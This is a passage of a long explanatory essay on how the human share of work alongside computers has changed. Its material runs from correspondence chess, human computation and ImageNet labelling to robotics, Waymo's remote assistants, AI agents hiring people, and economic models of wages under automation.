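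Edwards tried another approach against Sergey Osipov in the same final. He steered the game into a position where the pawns were locked, then spent dozens of moves shifting his pieces to induce Black to push a particular pawn. The plan had four steps. The first was easy, and the second took 37 moves. He believed he could complete the plan, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules of chess. He tried something quicker and still drew. Edwards suggested that long manoeuvres of this kind might be the main hope left for human players.

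The decline in wins began well before neural networks. The results in the table come from Edwards, the ICCF's list of champions, and its other records, including *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| World championship final | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | winner had 12 more wins than losses |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | winner had 6 wins and no losses |
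| 29th | 2015–2018 | winner had 3 wins and no losses |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | winner had 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | ten players shared the title |

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by November 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence chess tournaments ended in draws. At that rate, a final with 17 players and 136 games would have about three decisive games. The federation's server was about to host a trial of a new scoring system, which the organisers hoped would distinguish between draws. A win earns five points and an even draw gives each player two. If a game is drawn with unequal material, the player with more gets three points and the opponent gets one.

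The games may be drawn because people have nothing left to add, or because the engines now play so well that neither side makes a mistake the other can exploit. In the second case, even a perfect player could not beat them. The second explanation seems more likely for most of the draws, because chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly. Better judgment no longer has a chance to change the result, so the draws do not show that human judgment is worse than the engine's in every position.

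A more direct test would be to enter an unattended engine in a strong correspondence tournament. If it scored as well as the grandmasters, their work would be adding nothing measurable. Edwards's experience suggests that it would come close. A team need not fall behind the engine, because its human member can always play the moves the engine recommends. With days to think, a player who did this would match the engine but contribute nothing to the chess.

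### How a team can do worse than its better member

People often question the machine's answer, and outside chess they may not find out quickly when they were wrong to reject it. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person reviews every answer, corrects 3 of the 10 errors, and changes 8 of the correct answers to wrong ones. The team is right in 90 + 3 − 8 = 85 cases. If the person would have been right in 75 cases alone, the team does better than the person but worse than the AI.

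This reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the AI's errors and spoils only about 9 per cent of its correct answers, but she spoils more answers than she corrects because the AI gives nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones. In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, the reviewer helps only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*. This reviewer's corrections and mistakes balance when the AI is right about 77 per cent of the time, and above that level she does more harm than good.

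She could still help if she knew when to trust herself. If she overrode the AI in only the four cases where she was most confident, and was right in three of them, the team would be right in 92 cases, more than the AI alone. How much people contribute therefore depends on how well they can tell their good objections from their bad ones, as well as on how much they know. Günes had the opposite problem, because he deferred to his engines when he should have questioned them.

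### Experiments outside chess

Experiments up to 2023 followed much the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but considerably better than people alone.

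The average combines gains and losses that depended on which partner performed better alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 of a standard deviation. When the AI was better, adding people worsened the result by 0.54 of a standard deviation. Teams also did worse than the better partner on tasks that required a decision, such as judging whether a review was fake. They appeared to do better than either partner alone on tasks that required them to create something, but this gain was uncertain because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

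A decision task usually requires one answer, so if the person and the AI disagree, somebody has to choose between them. A report has many parts, and whichever partner is better at each part can contribute it. The person can keep the AI's second paragraph, discard its fourth and add information the AI lacked. This may be why people and AI did better together on creation tasks than on decision tasks, though most of these experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026.

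Two later trials in medicine had different results, partly because their participants differed. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage patients in five written cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case. But GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. The estimated difference was less than one point, with a margin of error of about eight, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the doctors' involvement.

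Members of the public did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a group using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Many left out important symptoms when describing the problem, and they did not always pick out the right condition when it appeared in the model's answer.

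This was partly a failure of communication, the obstacle that had worried Licklider most. The participants could write in ordinary English, but they did not know which facts mattered, and the model's replies did not reliably prompt them for those facts. Comparing them with the model alone is also slightly unfair to them, because the model alone was given a written description with the symptoms already noticed and selected, which a real patient would not have.

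*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for years. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. No AI worked alone, so the trial measures whether the machine helped people, not whether people helped the machine. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the developers' mistaken belief may be a more lasting finding than the slowdown. If experienced people cannot tell whether working with AI saves them time, there is some reason to doubt their accounts of what they contribute as well.

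### Who leads the work in AI research

AI research is a harder test than any of these because it has no fixed set of answers. It also bears directly on whether the partnership can last, since AI researchers are trying to build machines that need less human help. The best-known figures come from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in them.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so people were still involved even here. Anthropic measured the share itself and acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

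A rising share for Claude does not necessarily mean that people are doing less. Suppose researchers lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude leads 26 per cent of the 135 projects, but people still lead 100. If Claude had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, its share would be the same, but people would lead only 74. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much research people led in February and in August, as well as the shares.

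OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too was the company's own measurement. People still set its research priorities, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

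That proportion covers only the tasks that succeeded, so it leaves out those that failed despite a person's help and those that failed because nobody stepped in. An intervention could also be anything from restarting a stalled program to noticing that the experiment addressed the wrong question. Restarting a program needs little expertise and will probably be easy to automate, but noticing such mistakes may be most of a senior researcher's job.

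Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions) the research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one case with an OpenAI model and got a similar outcome.

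Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and the judges, who had spent months on the same questions, may have been inclined to find fault with an approach that differed from their own. Even so, the cases show which part of the work the agents could do. They could handle the engineering, which once took up much of a researcher's time, just as plotting and calculating took up 85 per cent of Licklider's. They still failed to produce a result that experts in the question would accept.

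These reports still show people choosing the problem, correcting the course and judging the result, which is close to Licklider's list of human functions. The evidence that this helps is uneven. OpenAI's report shows that people choose the problems, but not that they choose better ones than a machine would. The interventions are better evidence, because someone evidently thought the work would have gone wrong without them, but each also makes a fast system wait for a slow person. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to showing that human judgment caught something the machine had missed.

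Chess players once had a similar list of tasks. They chose the opening, told the engine where to look and decided which engine to believe. Engines learned to do these things well partly because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so developers could test millions of choices. Research results take much longer to judge, and the judgment is less certain. A result may look important for five years and then turn out to be a mistake, and experts may disagree about it even then. This makes a researcher's skill at choosing what to pursue and believe harder to automate than a chess player's, and harder to demonstrate.

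Some parts of research have a clear score, such as whether a program runs faster or a mathematical proof passes a computer check. For these, the history of chess is a closer guide, and people may not keep their advantage for long. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and wants to reduce the present need for human intervention. If it succeeds, people may keep setting the priorities mainly because the research is supposed to serve them.

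## 2003 to 2026: who does the seeing and moving for computers

Simon expected machines to acquire the abilities of the eyes, hands and legs last. Chess programs and AI research agents are a poor test of those abilities because they work almost entirely inside computers. In the early 2000s computers were still so bad at seeing that programmers began giving visual tasks to people. A program would run until it reached a step it could not do, such as recognising what was in a picture, then pass that step to a person and continue with the answer. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called this human computation. It reversed the roles in Licklider's partnership, because the program now set the questions and people did the routine work.

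### People as the eyes of a program

Search engines in 2003 found pictures mainly by the words around them on a web page, and many pictures had no useful words nearby. Von Ahn and his colleague Laura Dabbish made the ESP Game, which went online that year, to have players supply those words. The game paired two strangers who could not communicate and showed both the same picture. Each tried to guess what the other was typing, and when both had typed the same word, they scored and moved on. Because the picture was all they had in common, the word they agreed on nearly always described it. The game then barred later pairs from using that word for the same picture, so a picture collected several labels.

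Von Ahn and Dabbish reported in 2004 that 13,630 people playing a game had produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures in about four months. The players were unpaid and took part because they enjoyed it. Each pair agreed on about 3.9 labels a minute, so 5,000 people playing day and night would have produced 14 million labels a day. At that rate, each of the 425 million pictures Google had indexed would have had a label within about a month.

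In 2007 von Ahn and his colleagues began using website visitors, rather than game players, to transcribe scanned books and newspapers. Websites already asked visitors to type distorted letters, which programs could not read, to show that they were human. reCAPTCHA replaced those letters with words from the scans. Two text-recognition programs read each page, and if they disagreed about a word, the system showed it to a visitor beside a word it already knew, without revealing which was which. A visitor who typed the known word correctly was probably a person, so their reading of the unknown word counted as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and the system accepted a reading once it had two and a half votes. On 50 articles from The New York Times, this method got 99.1 per cent of words right, against 83.5 per cent for ordinary recognition software.

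Games and website tests work only for tasks that people will do for free. In 2005 Amazon opened a paid marketplace called Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk, which let humans beat AI*, the company first built it to help label products on its own shopping site. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* describes the jobs as labelling data, transcribing recordings and filling in surveys, generally for a few cents each.

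Suppose a shop wants to know which of its 10,000 product photographs show a handbag. Its program sends Mechanical Turk the first photograph, a yes-or-no question, a price of three cents, and an instruction to collect three answers. Three workers, possibly on different continents, accept the task from a list, look at the picture and answer. The program approves their payments and records the majority answer in the shop's database. Customers who then search for handbags don't know that people checked the photographs.

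Asking three people about each photograph and taking the majority answer improves accuracy. If each worker is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 99.1 per cent. The shop would pay its workers $900 for three answers to each photograph or $1,500 for five.

The shop clearly gains from this, but the benefit to the worker depends on her alternatives. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls joining the site in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home. She relied on it as a full-time job, although the work was typically underpaid. Amazon's supporters have said that workers chose to accept low pay, but she answers that she had no meaningful choice.

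### How the labels trained a replacement

The shop in this example uses each answer once, but researchers also collected answers to train programs. The most influential collection was ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began in 2007. They took categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning, and downloaded candidate pictures for each one from search engines. Many of the candidates were wrong, so workers on Mechanical Turk read a definition and marked the pictures that fitted it. Harder categories required more votes and more agreement, so a picture needed more agreement to count as a Burmese cat than as a cat. Nearly 50,000 workers in 167 countries took part. The finished collection held about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories.

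A neural network gives each picture a score for every category. During training, a program compares these scores with the human label and slightly changes millions of numbers inside the network to raise the right category's score. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Jordan expected engineers to automate whatever they could describe precisely, but with labelled pictures they could train a network to recognize cats without describing what a cat looks like.

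In a yearly contest that began in 2010, entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. The programs then made five guesses at the category of each new picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Error rate of the winning program |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
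| 2015 | 3.6% |

The large drop in 2012 came from a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. For a human comparison, Andrej Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, practised the task, then labelled 1,500 of the test pictures and got 5.1 per cent wrong. Another person, who had practised less, got 12 per cent of a smaller sample wrong.

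The winner in 2015 therefore did better than a trained person, though on a peculiar test that included well over a hundred breeds of dog. Most people cannot tell these breeds apart, but a network can learn them like any other category. The error rate also counts disagreements with the labels, even where the labels are wrong. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6 per cent of the labels in one of the contest's checking sets were wrong, so a network with a lower error rate than that may partly have learned the labellers' habits.

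A network trained on pictures that people have labelled can label any number of new ones without a worker looking at each. Meta's *Segment Anything* project of 2023 moved from human to automatic labelling within a single dataset. Annotators first outlined objects in photographs with a network's help. As the researchers repeatedly retrained the network on the results, the time an annotator needed for one outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. After people had helped with about 10 million outlines, the network drew the rest of the 1.1 billion without them, more than 99 per cent of the total.

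reCAPTCHA lost its purpose in much the same way. In 2014 Google reported that a network its researchers had built to read house numbers could solve the hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The test switched to choosing photographs of things like buses and traffic lights, and in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich published a program that passed that version every time. Websites can no longer assume that a visitor who sees well is a person.

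Mechanical Turk had a further problem, because its workers could use AI too. Mint reports a Swiss finding that as many as 46 per cent of them did. The researchers estimated between 33 and 46 per cent, based on a small group doing a single task, summarising text. Requesters have no reason to keep paying human prices for a machine's answers.

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk in July 2026 and closed the marketplace on 30 September. Its notice, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, mentions only an "assessment", so the closure does not prove that machines had taken over the work. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told reporters that Amazon had apparently invested less in the site while rival services grew. Some insurance and travel firms still depended on it and had to look for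 a replacement quickly. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, AI companies now tend to use specialist suppliers whose vetted experts can handle difficult cases and judge quality. Demand for human labels had shifted from recognising handbags to questions that machines still answered unreliably.

### What machines still fail to see

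By 2026 general-purpose AI models could describe photographs, read most handwriting and answer questions about charts, but they still made odd mistakes. They could explain how a clock works, yet Stanford University's AI Index, published that spring, reported that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time.

An Vo and colleagues tested a different weakness in 2025. They changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asked several leading models to count. The models usually gave the normal number and were right only about 17 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the mistake is serious for anybody who wants a machine to inspect things, since an inspector's job is largely to notice when something is wrong with a familiar object. Licklider assigned unlikely events to people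 for a similar reason, and collections of ordinary photographs contain few such events.

### What robots can do in unfamiliar places

Robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and six finished. The fastest robot took two hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed fresh batteries. A year later the winning robot finished in about 50 minutes, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. A closed road is much easier than Simon's rough terrain, and running does not require picking anything up, but few people in 1960 or 1988 would have expected a machine to run a half marathon faster than any human.

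Housework is much harder for robots. In 2025, Stanford researchers organised a contest in which programs attempted 50 long household jobs in a detailed simulation. The winning program completed about 12 per cent of its attempts, or scored 26 per cent when partly finished jobs were given credit. Results with real robots are also uneven. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported in April 2025 that its robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though not reliably. University of Pennsylvania researchers tried an earlier model from the same company on their own robot arm. In more than 300 attempts at everyday tasks, the model got less than halfway through on average.

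Long jobs are difficult partly because each step adds another chance of failure. A robot that performs each step correctly 98 per cent of the time will get through 20 steps without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time. To complete 99 jobs in 100 without a mistake, it would have to get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time. A robot that can notice a dropped fork and pick it up can be less accurate, so researchers put a lot of effort into recovery from mistakes.

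Robots last longer at a single task they have practised. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence said that one of its robots had made espresso for 13 hours, and that another had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. Figure AI said that its humanoid robots had worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina for 11 months, loading more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Both companies were reporting on their own machines. Figure also said that the forearm failed most often, and people repaired it.

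Robot demonstrations can hide how much of the work a person is doing. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal visited the company 1X to see NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home that 1X planned to deliver the following year. NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. An employee in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from another room, as he did for everything else she saw it do. Few companies publish how much of their robots' work is done by remote control, so a video of a robot doing chores is weak evidence that it can do them alone.

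### Recording people's movements

1X wanted its first customers to let remote operators work in their homes partly because the sessions would produce training data. This applies ImageNet's method to movement. Tony Zhao and colleagues described a common version in 2023. A person holds a pair of small robot arms and moves them through a task, and a larger pair copies every movement while cameras film the scene. The system records the images and the joint movements, and a network learns to predict the movements from the images. With about 50 demonstrations of a task, the robot could do jobs such as putting a battery in a remote control 80 to 90 per cent of the time, if the setting hardly changed.

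Robots need far more data to handle changes of setting. Fifty people at laboratories on three continents spent a year recording the DROID dataset, which has 76,000 demonstrations from 564 places but lasts only 350 hours. Generalist AI, a start-up, said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of people handling objects, as much as one person could produce in 135 years of working 2,000 hours a year.

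Companies also record people working without a robot, because that is cheaper. Some workers carry a gripper with a camera on it. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 on employees of an Indian data company who folded towels for hours with cameras strapped to their heads. Such a video shows where the hands went but not how hard they pressed, and a robot's hand differs from a human one, so a robot can learn only part of the task from it.

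Computers will probably take over movement more slowly than perception, mainly because they have less data to learn from. A worker on Mechanical Turk could label a picture in a second or two, and the internet supplied the pictures free. Robotics companies had no comparable store of recorded movements when they began to need one. A network trained on pictures also runs on any computer, whereas a robot that has learned to fold shirts still needs motors, fingers and somebody to replace them. But if people's lead in movement is only a head start, as Moravec thought, robots should eventually catch up given enough recordings.

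### Driverless cars that ask for help

Driverless taxis are the best case for measuring how much human help a moving machine needs, because they carry paying passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gave about 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. Over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had crashes that caused serious injuries 85 per cent less often than human drivers in the same cities, according to the company's own analysis, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

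When the software driving a Waymo car can't determine something with confidence, such as whether cones close a whole street or one lane, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks through the cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The software then accepts or rejects the advice. Nobody at Waymo normally steers the cars remotely. This is another example of human computation, with a car in place of the shop's database.

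Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That amounts to 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides. Assistants spend some of their time waiting, so this is an upper limit on the help they give per ride. It excludes the work of people who clean, charge and repair the cars. Markey also asked Waymo and its competitors how often their vehicles needed help, and they declined to say.

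Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, had been more open. In 2023 it said that its cars received remote help about once every four or five miles, for 2 to 4 per cent of their time on the road. At that rate, one assistant could in theory look after 25 to 50 cars. Cruise employed one for every 15 to 20, because requests do not arrive evenly and a taxi should not wait in traffic for an answer.

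In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from human assistants first. So many requests arrived at once that the assistants, who were there to deal with unlikely events, fell behind, and cars stood still in the streets.

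Remote help also works only when the software detects a problem. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Other problems require someone at the car. A Waymo car cannot leave if a passenger leaves a door open, and in early 2026 the company was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to go and shut it. One such job paid up to $11.25.

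### AI agents as employers

Waymo's staff arranged the door-closing through a delivery company. AI agents can make such arrangements themselves on RentAHuman, a website where they hire people for jobs in the physical world. According to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo created the site and launched it in early February 2026. People list their skills, location and price. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde* explains that an agent can search these profiles, advertise a job, choose an applicant and handle the payment, which the site holds until the work is done. The site adds 18 per cent, so a job that pays $100 costs the client $118. Every agent has a client, the person or company that gave it the task and remains responsible for what it does.

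The site had no shortage of people willing to work. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* found some 73,000 users and a few dozen listings in the first days. Nearly a week later the site claimed 377,000 users and more than 11,000 listings. The listings figure was probably misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. These offered 12,049 places in total, because one listing could seek hundreds of people for the same small social media task. The homepage advertised "12,049 total bounties" that day, so the site seems to have been counting each place as a separate job.

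The number of completed jobs is much smaller than either figure. Only 37 of the 303 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no filled places, so a client could evidently close a listing whether or not anybody had done the job. RentAHuman's homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of completed or paid tasks.

It is also hard to tell how many of the employers were machines. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through connections meant for software, though people can use those too. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from 31 May. The sites labelled 676 of them as coming from people and 72 as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable. In February the site had labelled none of the 99 listings that came through software connections as AI, and had labelled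 all or nearly all of them as human.

Of YeckehZaare's listings, 48.5 per cent required somebody to act in the physical world. The share was 75 per cent for listings with an agent or bot label and 45 per cent for those with a human label, as one would expect if the main thing software lacks is a body. But the 72 agent listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare leaves the difference for a later study to test. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

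Individual accounts are also discouraging. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself to AI agents for $5 an hour and, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* describes an agent that "hired" a man in Mexico to return a captured lobster to the sea. People supervised the whole job and gave the agent the pictures and videos it could not see itself. After two days, the man said he had not been paid, although the system had recorded a payment.

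By October little had changed. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) describes two completed tasks, including one for an artist that paid $70. The founder acknowledged that most of the clients were people, and four workers told the newspaper El País that no AI had ever hired them. The site shows that software can place orders for people to move and see on its behalf, but it does not yet show much demand from AI agents.

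### How far the human share can fall

Even these errands may help to train machines. RentAHuman offers clients a service for collecting "human data", and Clubic found that RentAHuman's terms allow uploaded material to be used to train AI models. More than a quarter of YeckehZaare's listings included a request for a video as proof of the work. A single payment for collecting a parcel on film may therefore cover both the errand and training data, though nobody has reported how much of this footage is used for training.

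The third premise of the case for permanence, that the difference in abilities will persist, has held up poorly for perception. Within about ten years of ImageNet, machines had taken over routine recognition from people, largely by learning from labels that people had supplied. People still help with unusual and ambiguous cases. Movement is at an earlier stage of the same process. People are still much better than machines at handling objects in places that nobody has prepared, and companies now pay them to record how they do it.

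As Kemeny argued, some situations may be too rare to be worth teaching to a computer, but fewer are that rare for a large fleet. If one driver meets a certain kind of blocked street once in ten years, some car in a fleet of 3,000 will meet it almost every day. The fleet will need people longest for situations that are rare even across all its cars.

However, the number of people need not fall when their share of the work does. If Waymo's rides doubled every year and the remote help needed per ride halved, the company would still employ 70 assistants on every shift. After five years, they would support 12.8 million rides a week, spending an average of about three seconds on each.

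## 2012 to 2026: whether economics gives people a lasting place

Waymo pays remote assistants because they can handle some situations that its software cannot. Economists have an argument for human work that would hold even if the software could handle every situation. Herbert Simon used it in 1960, when he predicted that businesses would employ more stenographers even though computers would be better at the job. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, applies it to the present in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but still thinks that most people could have well-paid work. One of his examples is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

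### Why a slower worker can still get the job

Suppose a machine can do 100 analyses or 10 inspections in an hour, and a person can do one of either. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 analyses for each inspection it does. A person gives up only one, and so has a comparative advantage in inspection. If a company needs 10 inspections, it can use the machine for an hour and give up 100 analyses, or use ten people for an hour and give up 10. Using the people leaves it with 90 more analyses.

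A better machine does not necessarily change this. If it becomes ten times faster at both tasks, it still gives up 10 analyses to do one inspection, and the person still gives up one.

The same numbers limit what the person can earn. The machine does 10 inspections an hour, so nobody has a reason to pay more than a tenth of the cost of a machine-hour for one inspection. The person does only one an hour, so she can earn at most that amount per hour.

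| Cost of a machine-hour | Most a person can earn per hour inspecting | What she could earn per hour doing analyses |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | 50 cents |
| $1 | 10 cents | 1 cent |

Even if comparative advantage leaves her a task, she may not be able to live on the pay. Her pay could be well below the maximum. If there are more people than inspections, some of them will have to do analyses, and competition will pull everyone's pay towards the right-hand column. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks and still costs $50 an hour, the most she can earn inspecting falls from $5 to 50 cents, even though her comparative advantage has not changed.

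It also treats her as slow rather than bad at the job. In another of Smith's examples, an AI doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 to the patient and a human doctor's is worth $200. The computing that the AI needs could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead, so it makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient. But if the computing cost only $100, the patient would gain $900 by seeing the AI and at most $200 by seeing the human doctor for free. A slow worker can make up for being slow by charging less, but a patient who needs only one diagnosis may not want a worse one, however little it costs.

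*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world very different from the one it describes. The worked example assumes, for example, that handing work to a person takes none of the machine's time. The machine does an inspection in six minutes. If it needs just as long to explain the job to a person and check the result, the company gains nothing by involving her, even if she works for free.

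### Whether machine time will stay scarce

Smith never claimed that good jobs were certain. His conclusion depended on some limit on the amount of AI that does not also apply to people, as he stressed when he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. The main limit he proposed was computing power, which AI uses and human brains do not.

Many readers had told him that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, so AI's time would become more valuable however much of it there was. This is right if the amount of computing is fixed. But suppose customers pay $50 for a machine-hour that a company could supply for $1. Unless something stops them, the company and its rivals will build more machines, and the price will fall towards $1.

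Smith's evidence is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But the cost of a calculation also depends on how many calculations the factory's chips can do. If a factory costs twice as much and its chips do four times as many calculations, each calculation becomes cheaper. This is roughly what happened over the decades in which Moravec recorded the falling price of computing.

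A limit on energy protects people less, because they need energy too. Smith thinks horses lost their place because they took up people's time and needed city land for stables, and both were worth more elsewhere, not because horses lacked a comparative advantage. People could lose their place in the same way if AI's owners outbid them for energy. If electricity is the machine's only cost and its price rises fiftyfold, the most a person can earn by inspecting also rises fiftyfold. But those earnings buy no more electricity than before, and her food and heating have probably become more expensive.

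Smith expects governments to prevent this, and in 2026 he argued for laws to keep data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Such laws would limit machine-hours and so support wages. But people's place would then depend on the law and on whoever can change it, while comparative advantage would decide only which jobs they did.

### How wages could collapse before machines can do everything

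*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to perform every task that people can. The model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. People can do any task, and improving technology lets machines do tasks further up the ranking. The economy needs every task, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

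At first, automation raises wages. Machines do more of the work, so people can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, which limit how much the economy can produce. But as more tasks are automated, there are eventually too many people for the tasks that remain, and some have to work alongside machines on automated tasks. They earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead, and competition brings everyone else's pay down to the same level.

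This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital, such as machines, and *L* the amount of labour. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. The figures below come from their formulas, with wages and output both set at 1 before automation.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
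|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by about 85 per cent while machines take over another 8 per cent of tasks. When the fall ends, machines still cannot do 9 per cent of the work. People may therefore stay ahead of machines at something and still earn no more than a machine, which weakens any defence of permanent partnership that relies on people staying ahead.

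The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable. With a hundred units of capital for each unit of labour, wages would keep falling until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after five. Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that in the 20-year case wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. In another scenario, a burst of automation lowers wages until investment catches up and they recover.

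Most of this follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how complex the hardest human tasks are. The model also assumes that a person and a unit of capital are equally productive at an automated task, so we can't tell from a final wage of 1 whether anyone could live on it. Its most useful result is the path wages take, because an economist who saw them rise between 50 and 80 per cent automation could not predict from that rise what came next.

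### Work that nobody needs to automate

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) starts where that model ends, assuming that computers can do all economically valuable work, and asks what happens as computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to grow unhindered, from supplementary work, without which the economy can keep growing. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power may go to more critical tasks, such as reducing existential risks.

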